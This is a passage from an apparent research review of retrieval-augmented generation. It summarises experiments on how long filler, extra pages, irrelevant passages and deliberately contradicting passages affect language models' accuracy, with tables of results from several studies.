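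The strictest version of the experiment blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the filler could only increase the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems was 62.8% without filler, and it fell by 11 points with 3,750 blocked tokens and by 21 points with 30,000. Distraction can't explain this drop. It may occur because the model rarely saw related pieces of text so far apart during training.

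Du and colleagues tested the commercial models only with blank space, and these models were mostly steadier. GPT-4o lost at most 2 points on the multiple-choice problems and 7 to 9 on school mathematics, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9. The published figures for Claude are identical on two different tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they shouldn't be relied on.

These experiments don't closely resemble RAG. Most of the tasks require calculation or reasoning after the model has found the evidence, while many factual questions require little more than finding it, which was the ability that declined least. Length also can't explain much of the loss with human-annotated passages, because three passages of 100 words take up roughly 400 tokens, far less than the shortest filler in the study. Length is a more plausible cause in systems that retrieve 50 or 100 documents.

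The paper includes one test closer to that case, in which GPT-4o had to find answers among many documents. As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on one set of questions and from 71% to 63% on another. The longer prompts also contained more potentially distracting documents, so the decline combines the effects of length and distraction.

### Needed pages alone and with others

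*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent set of 15,000 human-written questions about charts, tables and complex layouts in PDF files. Annotators recorded the pages that support each answer, so a model could be given each question with images of only those pages, with images of the three pages that a retriever ranked highest, with images of all the pages, or with no images. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,452 test questions, with half credit for partly correct answers.

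| Model | Question only | Needed pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |

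Every model did worse with retrieved pages than with the needed pages alone. The retriever sometimes missed a needed page, so Sourati and colleagues looked separately at 886 questions about tables and layouts for which the three retrieved pages included every needed page. Any drop in performance on these questions must come from the additional pages, the order of the pages, or chance variation in the answers.

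Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points on these questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9, while the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2. Most questions in the dataset need a single page, so the models usually received just two extra pages. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The Gemini models read the evidence more accurately when they received it alone.

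The comparison between model families isn't entirely fair, because the Gemini models received pages from one retriever and the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra from another. The choice of retriever probably isn't the main reason the families differed. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 used the same retriever as the Gemini models, and over the whole test they scored only 4.7 and 3.9 points lower with retrieved pages than with the needed pages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.7 points lower. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions, and the gap between conditions disappeared on single-page chart documents, where both supplied the same page.

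These losses are measured against giving the model only the needed pages, not against giving it no passage. Compared with the question alone, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 12% to 52%. Without the document, no model correctly answered more than 21% of the questions, or more than about 4% of those on tables, so the models had few correct answers that a passage could override. VELD-QA therefore shows that surrounding text can make models worse at using good evidence, but it tells us little about when a passage overrides what a model already knows.

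When given all the pages, the newest models (GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models) scored only 2 to 5 points lower than with the needed pages alone. They did better than with three retrieved pages because nothing they needed was missing. The models received documents of more than eight pages in batches, and a final step combined the findings, so this isn't a direct test of one very long prompt.

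Missing a needed page hurt these three models far more than having an extra one. When retrieval missed at least one needed page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower than they did with the needed pages. Removing pages to reduce distraction would therefore do them more harm than good unless the filter almost never discarded evidence.

Even with only the needed pages in the prompt, the best model reached 82%, so extra pages don't cause all the errors. Sourati and colleagues tested one cause by adding a human transcription of the relevant tables to the same pages. GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13 points. On tables from financial reports, it rose from 28% to 69%.

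The transcriptions put information already on the page into a more readable form, much like the rewriting test proposed earlier for the perplexity hypothesis. The result supports the idea that a model can fail to use evidence that a person would find clear. However, part of the gain may have come from the transcriptions pointing to the right table, and reading an image of a table is harder than reading plain text.

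### Expert evaluations in medicine

Benchmarks with short answers may not measure whether a model gives professionals the complete explanations and usable references they need. The most relevant tests are in medicine, where retrieval helps on average. *RAG-X* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which retrieval improved on the models' baseline performance with an odds ratio of 1.35. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, this ratio would raise its accuracy to about 67%.

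Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, and eighteen medical experts assessed the 800 answers. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A retriever designed for biomedical text supplied 16 passages from sources such as research abstracts, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

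Both models gave less factual and less complete answers with retrieval. Factuality fell most for GPT-4o, by up to 6%, and completeness fell most for Llama, by up to about 5%.

The experts also judged the earlier steps, which helps explain the result. They found only 22% of the passages relevant, even though a passage counted if it partly supported a single required statement. All 16 passages together covered 33% of what a correct answer needed to include. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages, and Llama cited 28%. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, nearly twice the share expected from choosing at random, but most were still irrelevant.

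Llama's answers were over 8% less factual when they cited irrelevant passages than when they cited relevant ones. This is consistent with poor passages causing the harm but doesn't prove it, since retrieval may fail most often on the hardest questions. The experts agreed only moderately about factuality, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because each expert rated all four answers to a question, the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the individual ratings. Both models are now old, and the VELD-QA results suggest that newer ones may handle irrelevant text better.

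Retrieval improved the references in a model's answers but lowered the ratings for accuracy in an ophthalmology evaluation. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, ten healthcare professionals assessed a model's answers to 100 patient questions, both with and without retrieval from about 70,000 specialist documents. Without retrieval, 21% of the references were correct and 45% were invented. With retrieval, 55% were correct. But the average accuracy rating fell from 3.52 to 3.23, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Completeness also fell slightly, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy in return for references that a doctor can check, depending on how serious the new errors are.

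The results were much better where retrieval was reliable. *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* used a specialist database on drugs that damage the liver, and the system found the right drug entry for all 25 test questions. Three liver specialists rated GPT-4o with retrieval highest overall of the six systems tested, and the two versions of GPT-4o without retrieval lowest. The study is small and covers one narrow subject, and its questions suited the database unusually well. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o on broad medical questions with mostly irrelevant passages, and retrieval made its answers worse.

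## Experiments with passages that contradict the model

Comparisons with real retrieval show that an answer changed, but rarely where the new answer came from. To trace its source, researchers can supply a passage that contradicts the model's own answer. They record the model's closed-book answer, which it gives without any passage, then add the passage and ask again. They count how often the model gives its own answer, the passage's answer or something else. If the passage's answer is false and the model repeats it, the passage probably caused the error.

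### One question, step by step

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built one of their tests from a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France:

1. The model answers "Paris" without a passage and writes a paragraph of supporting background.
2. A program replaces Paris with another place, Néma, which is a town in Mauritania. ChatGPT then writes a paragraph claiming that Néma is the capital, with a royal palace and a listing on the French government's website.
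3. A separate model checks that each paragraph supports its answer.
4. The tested model answers again with only its own paragraph about Paris in the prompt. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the model didn't hold the answer firmly.
5. The model receives the paragraph about Néma and chooses between Paris, Néma and "uncertain".

The usual summary of such tests is the memorization ratio:

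memorization ratio = own answers / (own answers + passage's answers)

The memorization ratio leaves out responses that match neither the model's own answer nor the passage's. Suppose a model gives its own answer 20 times in 100, the passage's answer 40 times and something else 40 times. Its memorization ratio is 33% (20 of 60), although it gave its own answer only 20% of the time.

### Three ways to create a conflict

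The three best-known designs obtain the conflicting text in different ways. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021) took real passages and replaced the answer with another name, a method called entity substitution. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write new passages. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, 2024) left the documents unchanged and chose questions that the models had answered wrongly without them.

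| Study | Conflicting text | Is the text true? | How often models kept the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Real passage with a swapped name | No | Up to 20% on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA |
| Xie and colleagues | Two passages written by ChatGPT | Sometimes | 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Real document | Yes | 0.1% to 6.2% on six datasets |

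The middle row gives memorization ratios and the other two give shares of all answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The results are useful for understanding the method, but all the models are several generations old, so they aren't a guide to how current systems behave.

### Swapped names

In one example, Longpre and colleagues took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They then asked the model whom the US fought in World War I, and it still answered "Germany".

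The main models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. Many of the training passages lacked the answer, so the models could often do better in training by ignoring the text. Models kept the original answer more often when trained with worse retrieval, and less often when trained on human-annotated passages. The memorization ratio was also higher on test questions whose answers appeared in the training set (27%) than on the others (1.5%). Much of the tendency to keep the original answer therefore came from the fine-tuning.

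Longpre and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, but they didn't test whether it could answer them without the passage. The model may have copied some of these answers from the passage without having learned them in training, in which case it had no learned answer to give instead of the one in a contradicting passage.

The models also gave many answers that matched neither source. One edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 such responses to swapped names, nearly half were invented answers that did not appear in the passage. A conflicting passage can therefore change a model's answer to something other than the answer in the passage.

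Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, extended the method to prompts with many passages. Even when they altered every passage that supported the answer, memorization remained at 2% to 15%. When they altered only some of these passages, the model favored the original answer.

### Fluent counter-evidence

Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a passage edited to call London the capital of the USA still said the city has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The commercial models they tested often kept their own answers when given such passages, but mostly accepted newly written paragraphs without these clues.

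Many of these changes were improvements. Xie and colleagues also included questions the models had answered wrongly, and for those the new paragraph supported the correct answer. For example, one model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the new paragraph correctly named Otto Preminger. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were right and wrong about equally often, so a high rate of switching doesn't imply an equally high rate of harm. The researchers also instructed the models to answer from the supplied evidence.

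A single supporting passage greatly raised the memorization ratio. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9% with two passages against its answer and 65.4% with one passage on each side. With one on each side, the ratio across all eight models ranged from 43% to 65%. When two passages opposed GPT-4's answer and one supported it, the ratio was still 50%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It matters for RAG because a typical prompt contains several passages, and a misleading one may appear alongside others that support what the model already knows.

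The order of the paragraphs affected some models more than others. Llama 2-7B's ratio was 33% when the paragraph supporting its own answer came first and 83% when it came second, while GPT-4's hardly changed. When Xie and colleagues cut the opposing paragraph down to its bare answer, ChatGPT adopted that answer on 19% of questions, down from 57%. Cutting the supporting paragraph in the same way made almost no difference.

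Language models may also be unusually likely to follow text written by another model. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave GPT-4 questions from Natural Questions, each with a retrieved passage and a generated one of similar length. GPT-4 answered 18% of the questions correctly when only the retrieved passage had led it to the right answer by itself, and 91% when only the generated passage had.

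The preference for generated text persisted with human-annotated passages. When Llama 2-7B was given one of these alongside a generated passage containing a wrong answer, about 73% of the answers that matched either passage came from the generated one. The preference was stronger when the generated text more closely resembled the question, and weaker when the researchers cut that text off partway, as retrieval systems often do to real documents. Ordinary passages are less tailored to the question, so results with fluent counter-evidence probably overstate how readily ordinary passages would change a model's answer.

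### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

Kortukov and colleagues removed every question that a model had answered correctly without a document. They also removed answers that were compatible with the document, including those that were too broad. In one remaining case, a model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the document said it was cholera.

The models rarely kept their wrong answers, but they often failed to give the right one. Averaged across the datasets, Llama 2-7B corrected its original error in 77% of cases, changed to a different wrong answer in 21%, and kept the error in 1.6%. The main problem was therefore extracting the right answer from the document.

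Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the document. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It gave the same answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2-7B, the chance of keeping a wrong answer was 4 to 11 percentage points higher when the document contained that answer.

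To test whether a model is more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer appears in the text, Kortukov and colleagues added the answer after the document, labeled "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases instead of 0.4%, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 77%. Masking the wrong answer in the original documents reduced how often it was kept by less than 2 percentage points and usually didn't raise accuracy, so poor reading must also have caused some of the errors.

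This study measures how often passages fix errors (the gain rate). It can't measure losses, because it excludes questions the model already answers correctly. If the same bias applies to right answers, it should help a model keep them, since a good passage usually contains the answer the model already knows. That would be another reason why retention exceeds gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

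### Implausible text and confident models

*ClashEval* varied how far the answer in the passage was from the truth. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. For numerical answers, the researchers multiplied the true value by factors from 0.1 to 10. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the source document and 30 mg with it, which was the dose the document gave. When the document was altered to say 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when the altered value was 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Across the dataset, models followed the document less often as the altered value moved further from their own answer.

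An implausible passage could also help a model find the right answer. GPT-4o initially named Kharkiv as the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov. When the document gave the comical name "Simpsonsopolis", the model correctly answered "Simferopol". The altered name may have served as a hint.

Resisting false documents didn't make a model much worse at learning from true ones. GPT-4o replaced its own right answer with a document's false one 61% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 31% of the time. Both adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time when only the document was right.

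Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers, which the researchers measured by token probability. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Such a weak effect may partly correct for overconfidence, since GPT-4o's average confidence was 68% but its closed-book accuracy was 47%.

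Adding four related documents made both models less likely to adopt a document's false answer, but also less likely to use a correct one. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, the share of cases in which it adopted the false answer fell from 58% to 38%. When only the document was right, the share in which it used the correct answer fell from 90% to 87%. For Claude 3 Opus, the first rate fell less, from 29% to 24%, and the second fell more, from 90% to 78%. The researchers deliberately included far more errors than ordinary documents contain, so these rates describe how the models respond to errors, not how often errors occur.

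### Five recent models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they tested different situations. In the first, the model sees only a contradicting document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model's own answer competes with the document's, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the task tells the model which source to use.

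The experiments used 450 PopQA questions, divided equally among those about obscure, middling and famous subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same kind as the true one and stated it confidently in one sentence. For a question about who directed a little-known film, the sentence named David Nutter instead of the real director, Gus Trikonis.

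The study used 9,970 calls to five models. Of these, 2,250 contained only the question, 2,250 put the false sentence before it, and 2,250 included the false sentence, the question and the model's earlier answer. In another 2,220 calls, the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the user replied with the false sentence and repeated the question. The remaining 1,000 calls tested instructions. The table shows closed-book accuracy and how often each model followed the false sentence, both in percent.

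| Model | Closed-book accuracy | False sentence alone | Told of its earlier answer | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |

Jeripity Venkata attributes the lower rates in the last column to the model's prior commitment. But only the prompt in that condition included a warning that a new source disagreed, and this warning may have caused part of the drop. A control could keep the conversation the same and remove the warning.

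Closed-book accuracy was only 40% to 62%, so many of the answers that changed were already wrong. The study separates known from unknown questions only for the condition in which models saw their earlier answer. In that condition, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of its known questions and Claude on 93.2%, almost the same as on unknown ones. Llama followed it on 57% of known questions and 83% of unknown ones. The high rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude therefore weren't just a result of including questions they couldn't answer.

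Models were more likely to resist when the subject was famous. The next table divides the last column above by popularity.

| Model | Obscure (%) | Middling (%) | Famous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |

The pattern was clear for every model except Gemini, whose result depended on the statistical method. The main analysis doesn't control for whether the model initially answered correctly, so popularity may partly reflect which answers the model already knew. When the false sentence stood alone, only Llama showed a clear popularity effect. The other models followed the sentence so often that popularity could make little difference.

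Llama resisted some sentences because the substituted answers were absurd. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Llama's popularity effect in the conversation test weakened but didn't disappear when all 60 questions on which the model had resisted the lone sentence were excluded.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether models resist more when a fact's record is stable, measured by the number of edits to its subject's Wikidata entry. Edit counts didn't predict resistance after controlling for popularity. But Augenstein reports that how often a fact changes was the strongest and most consistent predictor in her group's tests. Surprisingly, false text persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that do. The results may differ because PopQA contains mostly stable facts, and because edits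 to a whole entry are a poor measure of changes to one fact.

### When the instruction names the source to use

In the last 1,000 calls, each model answered 100 of the questions under two instructions. One told it to use only the document and no prior knowledge. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. The false sentence was the same under both instructions.

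All five models followed the document essentially every time under the first instruction. Under the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. These figures appear to leave out responses that gave neither answer. The study's results by popularity imply rates of about 5% to 63% when all 100 questions are counted.

For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, the instruction had a far larger effect than popularity or prior commitment. The models still had access to their own answers when they repeated the false sentence. A prompt that states a fact and then asks about it resembles a reading exercise, where repeating the stated answer is reasonable. The 99.1% figure for Claude may therefore reflect how it interpreted the task more than what it would assert as true.

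DeepSeek is an exception. It followed the false sentence less often when its own answer appeared earlier in the conversation (53%) than when it was told to ignore the document. The two tests used different numbers of questions, but the result suggests that an instruction is not always the most effective way to make a model rely on its own knowledge.

An instruction that suits one task can harm another. *Task Matters* reports that a passage that contradicts the model has little effect on tasks that need hardly any knowledge but does much more harm on tasks that depend on it.

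### Sensitivity to a single sentence

Experimenters can easily control false sentences, but the results depend heavily on details of the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Most of the prompts replaced a country's capital with another country's, such as by stating that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the real one. With 218 countries, this produced 47,299 prompts.

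Changing only the form of the question shifted how often a model gave its memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. The largest shift occurred when researchers gave Qwen3-14B an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" instead of a question-and-answer format, with the same false statement in both prompts. A single rate therefore cannot describe how much a model relies on supplied text.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a fluent, coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. This supports Jeripity Venkata's view, which his own experiments didn't test, that coherence explains part of the gap between swapped names and fluent counter-evidence. But prompt wording can have a much larger effect, so it could also explain much of the gap.

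The popularity effect appeared in only 17 of the 31 models. It was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which may have been trained on enough text to store even rare facts securely, or the frequency measure may not match their training data. Further training after the initial stage increased reliance on memory by an average of 21 points in one group of Mistral's models but reduced it by 13 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

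The study's closed-book checks show that a lack of knowledge can easily be mistaken for deference to the text. Some small models almost never gave the right author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But they didn't know any of the authors without the false statement either, so they had no correct answer to abandon.

Models can also follow edited passages far less often than lone sentences. GPT-5.5 followed Jeripity Venkata's lone sentences 98% of the time without being told to trust them, whereas GPT-5.6 followed the edited passages of Zhou and colleagues only about 20% of the time when told to do so. The model versions, questions and prompts all differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 98% figure to ordinary RAG.

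### From planted falsehoods to relevant passages

The experiments show that models often repeat a false answer from the prompt, even when they would answer correctly without it. But a human-annotated passage usually supports the right answer, so following it can make a model's answer worse only when the passage supports a wrong one, for example because it describes a different person with the same name or gives an outdated figure.

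In *ClashEval*, Llama 3 lost about 79% of its right answers when the document was false. If the closely related Llama 3.1-8B behaved the same way, a rough estimate is that 100 of the 1,028 Natural Questions it knew, or 10%, would have to come with misleading passages to account for the 80 answers it lost.

That seems high compared with the 6% of plainly wrong labels that Wang, Reimers and Gurevych found, especially since a passage without an answer is less harmful than one that asserts a false answer. Most questions also had several marked passages, and the results of Xie and colleagues suggest that one good passage greatly weakens the effect of a bad one. The model's reliance on false text therefore probably explains some of the losses but not all.

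In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024), Augenstein's group found that conflicts are also rare in real retrieved text. The group collected 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a piece of evidence, most of it from web searches. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim. By contrast, in the artificial dataset CounterFact, 97% of the passages that supported a claim contradicted Llama 3.1-8B's own verdict. The group also found that no single feature of a real passage, such as length or perplexity, reliably predicted whether a model would use it.

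Models sometimes change their answers even when the passage doesn't contradict them. Xie and colleagues showed each model only a paragraph it had written to support its own answer, after checking that the paragraph did support it. ChatGPT still changed 4.7% of its answers on PopQA, and GPT-4 changed 3.9%. The range across eight models was 2.3% to 16.6%, similar to the 3% to 14% of known answers that models lost with human-annotated passages. The two measures aren't equivalent, because Xie and colleagues included wrong answers as well as right ones. But the models can't have made these changes by deferring to a rival answer in the text, because the text supported their original answers.

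Harmless edits can have a similar effect. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for it, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of these responses, 40% were other forms of the original answer, which the scoring had rejected. Others were unrelated words from the passage or made up.

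None of the main conflict experiments reports the case that matters most here, in which the model and a real passage both have the right answer. Researchers could start with questions that a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a human-annotated passage. Where the new answer appears in the passage, they could mask those words, as Kortukov and colleagues did, and ask again. If the model returned to its original answer, that would be evidence that the masked words caused the error. A different wrong answer would point to unstable knowledge or poor reading. As a control, researchers should apply similar masking to passages for questions that the model still answers correctly, because the edit itself may change some answers.

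## Experiments with unrelated passages and changed instructions

A passage can make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer, through either adoption or suppression. In adoption, the model repeats a wrong answer from the passage, as most models did with planted falsehoods in the conflict experiments. In suppression, the model stops using what it learned in training because the prompt contains text, even if that text offers no other answer. Researchers call both over-reliance on context, but the difference matters in practice because accurate passages prevent adoption, while even an accurate passage could cause suppression if it lacks the answer.

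Conflict experiments, in which a passage contradicts what the model knows, can't easily show whether the model weighed the passage against its memory or never drew on its memory at all. For example, a model that knows Suzanne Young wrote *The Program* may read a passage that names someone else and repeat that name for either reason. An unrelated passage removes this ambiguity because it names no other author for the book. If the model then fails to name Young, it can't be because it adopted the passage's answer.

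The reason could still be an instruction. Researchers can test this by prompting the model with and without the unrelated passage, in each case under an instruction that allows it to use its own knowledge and under one that forbids this. If known answers disappear only when the model is forbidden to use its own knowledge, it is following the instruction. If adding the passage makes them disappear even when the model is allowed to use that knowledge, the passage is suppressing them.

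### Known facts beside four kinds of passage

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EchoQA in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They asked six models multiple-choice questions about single facts, with "unknown" as an option, and kept only the facts that each model got right. They then paired these facts with four kinds of passage. The table uses their example of a model that knows the earth is spherical.

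| Condition | Passage | Question | Knowledge needed for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The earth is spherical. | What shape is the earth? | Passage or memory |
| Complementary | Z-man was born on earth. | What shape is the planet Z-man was born on? | Passage and memory |
| Conflicting | The earth is flat. | What shape is the earth? | Memory |
| Irrelevant | The earth orbits the sun. | What shape is the earth? | Memory |

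In the supportive condition, which the main conflict experiments leave out, the model has just answered the question correctly and the passage states the same answer. On biology questions that needed one fact, GPT-4o mini scored 99.0%, Llama 3.1-70B 97.8% and Llama 3.1-8B 93.3%, so the models still missed 1% to 7% of the facts. These losses are similar in size to those with human-annotated passages, and neither the adoption of a false answer nor a lack of evidence can explain them. However, the passages were short structured facts rather than ordinary prose.

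The irrelevant condition is the main test of suppression. For the factual questions from PopQA, the models received one to four passages about other subjects. For example, the question about *The Program* came with passages about the novelists Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy, and the answer options were Suzanne Young, Gregg Hurwitz and "unknown".

Cheng and colleagues tried three instructions. The neutral one told the model to combine the supplied information with its own knowledge. A firmer one added that the information wasn't sufficient and that the model should use its own knowledge. The firmest told the model that it had the knowledge and should first write out what it knew about the question. The table shows how often, in percent, each model answered "unknown".

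| Model | Neutral | Told the text is insufficient | Told to state its knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

This is good evidence of suppression. The neutral instruction invited the models to use their own knowledge, yet five of the six still failed to give about half or more of their known answers. With conflicting passages on the same kind of question, all six models chose "unknown" only 2% to 7% of the time, because the text contained an answer they could use.

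Distraction doesn't explain the withheld answers well. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues gave three models a biology fact they didn't know and asked about it. Adding one to four irrelevant facts changed accuracy by about 1 point for two models and lowered it by 6 points for Llama 3.1-8B. The models could find a needed fact among irrelevant ones in the prompt, but had more trouble when the fact was only in their weights.

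Most of the withheld knowledge was still available to the models. Under the firmest instruction, most of them reached about 80% accuracy with irrelevant passages. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from lucky guesses in the selection test, where some questions were as simple as whether cats prey on fish, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the firmer instructions aren't a practical remedy, because in a working system the prompt can't state in advance that a passage is insufficient. Having the model write out its own knowledge first resembles the draft-answer prompts that Cao and colleagues tested. Those prompts helped most models keep right answers but made them use the documents less.

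### What the 60% figure covers

Cheng and colleagues report that all the models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of scientific cases. These cases were biology questions from ALCUNA, a dataset of fictional organisms made by altering the records of real ones, so the figure isn't a general rate for all knowledge. On commonsense questions with irrelevant passages, the GPT and Llama models reached up to 80% accuracy under the neutral instruction alone.

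Some of the biology cases are also weak examples of lost knowledge. In the complementary condition, Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" to 24% of the questions without a passage and to 63% with one. One question asked what an organism eats if it shares a roost with *Myotis lucifralis*, an invented bat. Without a passage, the model treated the invented bat as the little brown bat, a real species, and picked a family of moths because the other options weren't plausible prey for a bat.

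The passage identified the roost partner as *Myotis nattereri*, a real bat. The model answered "unknown" because the passage didn't include what this bat eats, though it added that the moths would be a reasonable guess. This counts as a failure in the scoring, and the model did fail to use relevant knowledge. But it had reached its first answer by misreading a name and eliminating the other options, so part of the passage's effect was to make the model more cautious about an inference that had been right by luck.

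Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1-70B answered correctly without the passage and wrongly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and sometimes also stated that the information was insufficient. The "unknown" rate of o1-preview fell from 66% to 46% with the passage, so not every model became more hesitant.

Cheng and colleagues suspect the cause is later training, when models learn from examples that pair an instruction, a question, and sometimes a text with an answer. Such examples may teach a model to answer from either the text or memory, but not from both. The researchers didn't test this idea. The neutral prompt might also have affected the results, since it described the passage as basic information to refer to and instructed the model to choose "unknown" if it couldn't answer.

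### One small model told to use only the context

*In RAG We Trust?* uses control tests to examine the effect of a prompt that forbids the use of memory. One compressed version of Llama 3.1-8B answered 49 questions, three times each in every condition. Because the tests cover only this model and only 37 of the questions are distinct, they are best read as a case report.

| Text in the prompt | Instruction | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
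|---|---|---|---|
| None | Use your own knowledge | 83.7 | 0 |
| Three retrieved passages | Use only the context | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| Three true but unrelated passages | Use only the context | 0 | 100 |

When passages were added, the prompt also told the model to answer only from them and to reply "Not enough information" if they fell short, so the text alone may not explain the lower scores. The model scored 6 points lower with accurate retrieved text, and it gave a refusal of this kind in all 147 runs with unrelated passages. Those refusals don't show that the model had lost its knowledge. They correctly reported that the passages lacked the answer, and they count as errors only because the scoring requires the true answer.

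If the model merely gave supplied text more weight than memory, it should sometimes have answered from memory when the text contained nothing relevant to the question. It never did, as expected if it was strictly following its instructions.

The losses with retrieved passages fit the same explanation. The model gave wrong answers to eight questions that it had answered correctly without text, and these were the questions for which retrieval missed the needed evidence. Eight questions are at least 16% of the set, far more than the net drop of 6 points, so the passages must have corrected some other answers. Random variation in the model's output explains little, because two runs with identical prompts and retrieved passages gave 115 and 114 correct answers.

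The experiment didn't test unrelated text with permission to use memory, or the instruction to use only the context with no text supplied. These two conditions would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instruction. Without them, the paper's broader statement that context replaces parametric knowledge is supported only for prompts that tell the model to answer from the context alone.

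### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

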